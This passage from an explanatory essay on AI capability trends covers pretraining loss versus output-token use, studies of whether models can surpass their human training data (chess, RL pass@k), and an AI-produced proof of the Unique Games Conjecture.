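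Scores at the top of the scale are also becoming less precise. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is about 3 points wide for o3 and nearly 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As models solve the easier benchmarks, the score depends on a shrinking number of hard ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But this imprecision can hide only a small change. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year, nine months would have put scores about 10 points above the old trend, well outside those ranges.

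Scores on individual tests can change much faster than the index. 虎嗅网 cites OpenAI's figures for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of them unaided in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. Loss was falling fast during that period, but without figures for 2025 we can't tell whether progress on these tasks had sped up.

On December 5, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered another explanation in a METR research note, which had less review than METR's full reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that uses them well can plan, check its work and try again. Both the ECI and the MCI let models write a lot before answering, so using these tokens better can raise scores even when loss hardly changes.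 The balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models.

An invented calculation shows what this would require. Suppose each 0.01 nats of lower loss adds 0.7 points, and scores rise by 14 points a year throughout:

| | Before February 2026 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss per year | 0.022 | 0.156 |
| Points per year from lower loss | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Points per year from better use of output tokens | 12.5 | 3.1 |

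Progress in using output tokens would have had to slow down just as the loss began to fall faster. That could be a coincidence, but OpenAI has a limited number of chips and researchers. If it concentrated them on RL until late 2025 and then moved some back to pretraining, that would explain both changes.

Two pieces of evidence fit the hypothesis. First, according to 虎嗅网, OpenAI research published on November 10 found that as pretraining loss falls, models get better at complex reasoning without writing out a chain of thought. If METR's researchers are right, this ability should depend on loss. Second, GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of GPT-5.5 that answers quickly, has an ECI of 144, compared with 159 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-4.5 by 21 points, although their losses are about the same. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant share a base model, most of that lead disappears when the model doesn't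 reason at length. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the two share a base model, and their later training may also differ.

Scoring OpenAI's whole series with the same tight limit on output tokens would test the hypothesis directly. If it is right, the scores should have risen slowly while the loss was flat, then started rising sharply in 2026.

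## 2024 to 2026: can a model trained on human text do better than its authors?

A perfect predictor given the start of an average essay would finish it as an average essay, because a brilliant ending would be a bad prediction. So even if predicting text takes more ability than writing it, a model that had this ability would not show it by default. For a model to produce better work than its sources, someone has to make it do something other than imitate them.

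### Averaging out mistakes

The simplest change is to how a model uses its probabilities to choose an output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records from the website Lichess, one character at a time. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The networks were never given the board, the players' ratings or the rules.

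The sampling temperature, T, changes the probabilities from which a model draws each token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to the best move and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to three mistakes. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the best move's probability rises to 0.53, and at T = 0.001 the model plays it practically every time.

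At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, higher than anyone in their training data. They outplayed the best of those players only at low temperatures. A player rated 1500 should score more than 90 percent against one rated 1000, but 1500 is still an ordinary level, the rating Lichess gives new players.

This happens because weak players often find a good move, and when they miss it, they make different mistakes. A network that predicts all of them at once gives the shared good move the highest probability, so always playing the most probable move works like a majority vote. In 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, choosing moves at temperature 0.001 instead of temperature 1 raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Much of the gain came from a small number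 of positions.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out when a model can beat the best player in its data. A network that matches its data perfectly plays each move as often as the players do, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low enough temperature, the network beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most probable move would. This works when the data comes from a single player who is right apart from random slips, or from a group whose members each know a different part of the game and guess elsewhere. It fails when most players make the same mistake, because the mistake is then the most probable move. The proofs assume unlimited data and players who all face the same positions.

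The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough, and they found less variety in the moves that players chose in common positions. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Three training sets are too few to establish this. It may instead be that a network of this size that isn't given the board position can't play much above 1500, since the other two networks also stopped near there.

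Lowering the temperature makes a model a worse predictor. In the example with four moves, the loss on the players' actual moves rises from 1.28 nats at T = 1 to 1.36 at T = 0.5, because the players make mistakes more often than the adjusted probabilities imply. The model identifies the most common move by predicting accurately, but it plays better when it chooses that move more often than the players do.

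Zhang and colleagues found that low temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. But they warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also draw on knowledge that no single author had. People have made discoveries by combining findings from separate papers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that Raynaud's patients tend to have unusually viscous blood, but Swanson found no paper that connected the two. A small trial later found that fish oil helped some patients.

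A model that has learned both sets of papers has the information it needs to make that connection. But pretraining does little to encourage this, because the authors never made the connection, so an accurate continuation of a paper from either set would leave it out. Either someone has to ask the model for the connection or later training has to reward making it.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows barely faster than n. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the model used advanced results from algebraic number theory to construct sets with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture,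 however small it is. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field.

The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, so people could build on the idea once they had seen it. Nobody had found it in 80 years, although the number theory it needed was available.

### Asking for an author better than any in the data

Sutskever suggested in 2023 that a model could work out what an imaginary person of far greater ability would do. In chess, this would mean training a model on games labelled with the players' ratings, none above 1500, and then asking it for a game by someone rated 2500. The model would have to extend the trend it had seen between 1000 and 1500. It could easily extend the decline in blunders, but strong players also use ideas that never appear in weaker players' games, and the model couldn't infer those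 ideas from any trend in those games.

With ordinary text, low loss can also make some prompts less effective. For example, a prompt might begin "Published in 2050, this paper presents the cure for Alzheimer's disease". Sentences like that come from science fiction, so an accurate predictor continues with fiction. A more accurate one would assign an even lower probability to a real paper, whether or not it could work out a cure. Developers mostly avoid this by training the model further to give correct answers rather than likely ones.

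### The case for a ceiling

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks but probably can't, on its own, make it superhuman at most of the important ones. New theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition missing from existing text. Silver and Sutton also say that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will.

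They also argue that a model inherits its authors' errors. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained them through Newtonian mechanics. People got past each view by making hypotheses and running experiments, which a model that only reads cannot do. Training on human feedback has a similar defect, since a model can't discover strategies that its judges undervalue.

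Silver and Sutton's alternative is for systems to learn from the results of their own actions. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through trial and error with a program that checks proofs. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver repeated the argument in a later talk in Heidelberg, where, according to Physics World, he said that giving an AI the knowledge people already have does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and have no goal against which their output could be judged wrong.

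The best reply to Sutton is Yudkowsky's point that text also records events, such as the results of experiments. Babylonian scribes recorded eclipses for centuries and read them as omens. A model trained only on their tablets could lower its loss by learning how eclipses recur, perhaps more accurately than the scribes did, because the dates they recorded did not depend on their theory of omens. The model would still interpret eclipses as omens if asked what they meant.

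This reply has limits, because a model in pretraining can't choose which experiment to run next. If everyone shares an error and no recorded observation contradicts it, the loss won't correct it, just as the majority vote in chess fails when most players make the same mistake.

Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". OpenAI's loss had hardly moved between GPT-4 and early 2025, which fitted that claim, but it fell much faster in 2026. Part of that fall may have come from model-written text, so the fall only partly counts against them. Their main claim is also about imitation in isolation, which is narrower than people sometimes assume, and AlphaProof itself started from human proofs.

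### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

Whether reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model better than the people who wrote its training text depends on how RL changes the base model. In the usual method for mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

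They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, that is 92 percent for 256 attempts. An invented test with two problems shows how the measure can reverse a comparison:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
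| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this reversal in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its RL version. In one of the team's training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

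Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest questions it had solved in a set of school problems and found valid reasoning for 24 of the questions, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. They also found that the base model's perplexity on the RL model's answers was as low as on the more typical of its own answers. The base model could therefore plausibly have written the RL model's answers itself, though this test covered only two problems. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve.

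If Yue and colleagues' finding also held for the strongest models, it would support the view that predicting text produces superhuman ability, because the base model could already have proved any theorem that it proved after RL. RL would only have made the proof easier to get. But they studied fairly small models and short training, and left open whether more RL would change the result.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer on a wider range of tasks. Scores rose by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Yue and colleagues agree that RL raises average scores, so these gains don't settle the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which long, carefully controlled RL did extend the range of problems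 a model could solve.

Cai and colleagues also explain why ordinary RL might fail to do so. A common method scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight answers per problem and a 1 percent chance of success on each, this happens 92 percent of the time, so the model learns least from problems just beyond its reach.

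To get around this, Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every problem, then picked ten problems it had barely solved and ten it had not solved at all. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then applied ordinary RL, and went through this cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that a small amount of help lets RL extend a model's range, but not that RL can do so unaided, because the new reasoning came from the teacher.

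The dispute is partly about how many attempts should count. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts a base model would produce any proof. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises the rate per step to 99 percent, the model would complete it 13 percent of the time. The base model could do each step, but in practice nobody could have obtained the whole proof from it. For work this long, making a model more reliable has nearly the same effect as giving it a new ability.

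### The Unique Games proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, in arithmetic that wraps around at some large number. Even when 99 percent of the equations can be satisfied at once, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for finding them would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

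Arguments of this kind use a code, a way of writing out a value with so much redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the proof on the day of its release. Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two she would have expected. The computer language Lean has checked the proof.

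Averaging can't explain this result, because no majority of earlier papers used the new code. Combining known ideas explains more of it. In the abstract of a talk that Aaronson posted three weeks later, Moshkovitz described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". Earlier attempts on the conjecture had used the Hadamard code, an old tool, and got stuck on an obstacle that the new construction gets around. Human mathematicians also make many of their discoveries by changing a known tool until it works, so building on an old code doesn't make this one less new.

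The proof refutes the strongest version of the ceiling argument, which holds that a system that starts from human text can't produce an important idea missing from that text. It does not show that people couldn't have found the idea. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof, so experts were still making progress. The model's clearest advantage is speed. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the release used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

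Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so an elaborate system built around the model is unlikely to explain them. Aaronson adds that OpenAI used its latest general model rather than a special one, and that the model solved roughly a tenth of about 4,000 problems.

It is much harder to say how much of the achievement came from pretraining. OpenAI didn't describe the model's training in its announcement, but it almost certainly used extensive RL. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that their earlier Math Olympiad model used both RL and longer thinking time, and that going from minutes of thinking to hours had brought surprising gains. The Unique Games proof therefore doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, so it can't test Silver and Sutton's claim about it.

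OpenAI could give the base model the same problem, many attempts and a program to check them. A correct proof would show that predicting text had been enough, but a failure would show little, since a base model can be good at every step and still never finish. Pretraining and RL also don't make separate contributions that can simply be added together. In the example with 200 steps, a base model that got only half of them right would practically never complete a proof, so RL on proofs of that length would have nothing to reinforce. A base model that got 90 percent right would still need RL before anyone saw a completed proof.
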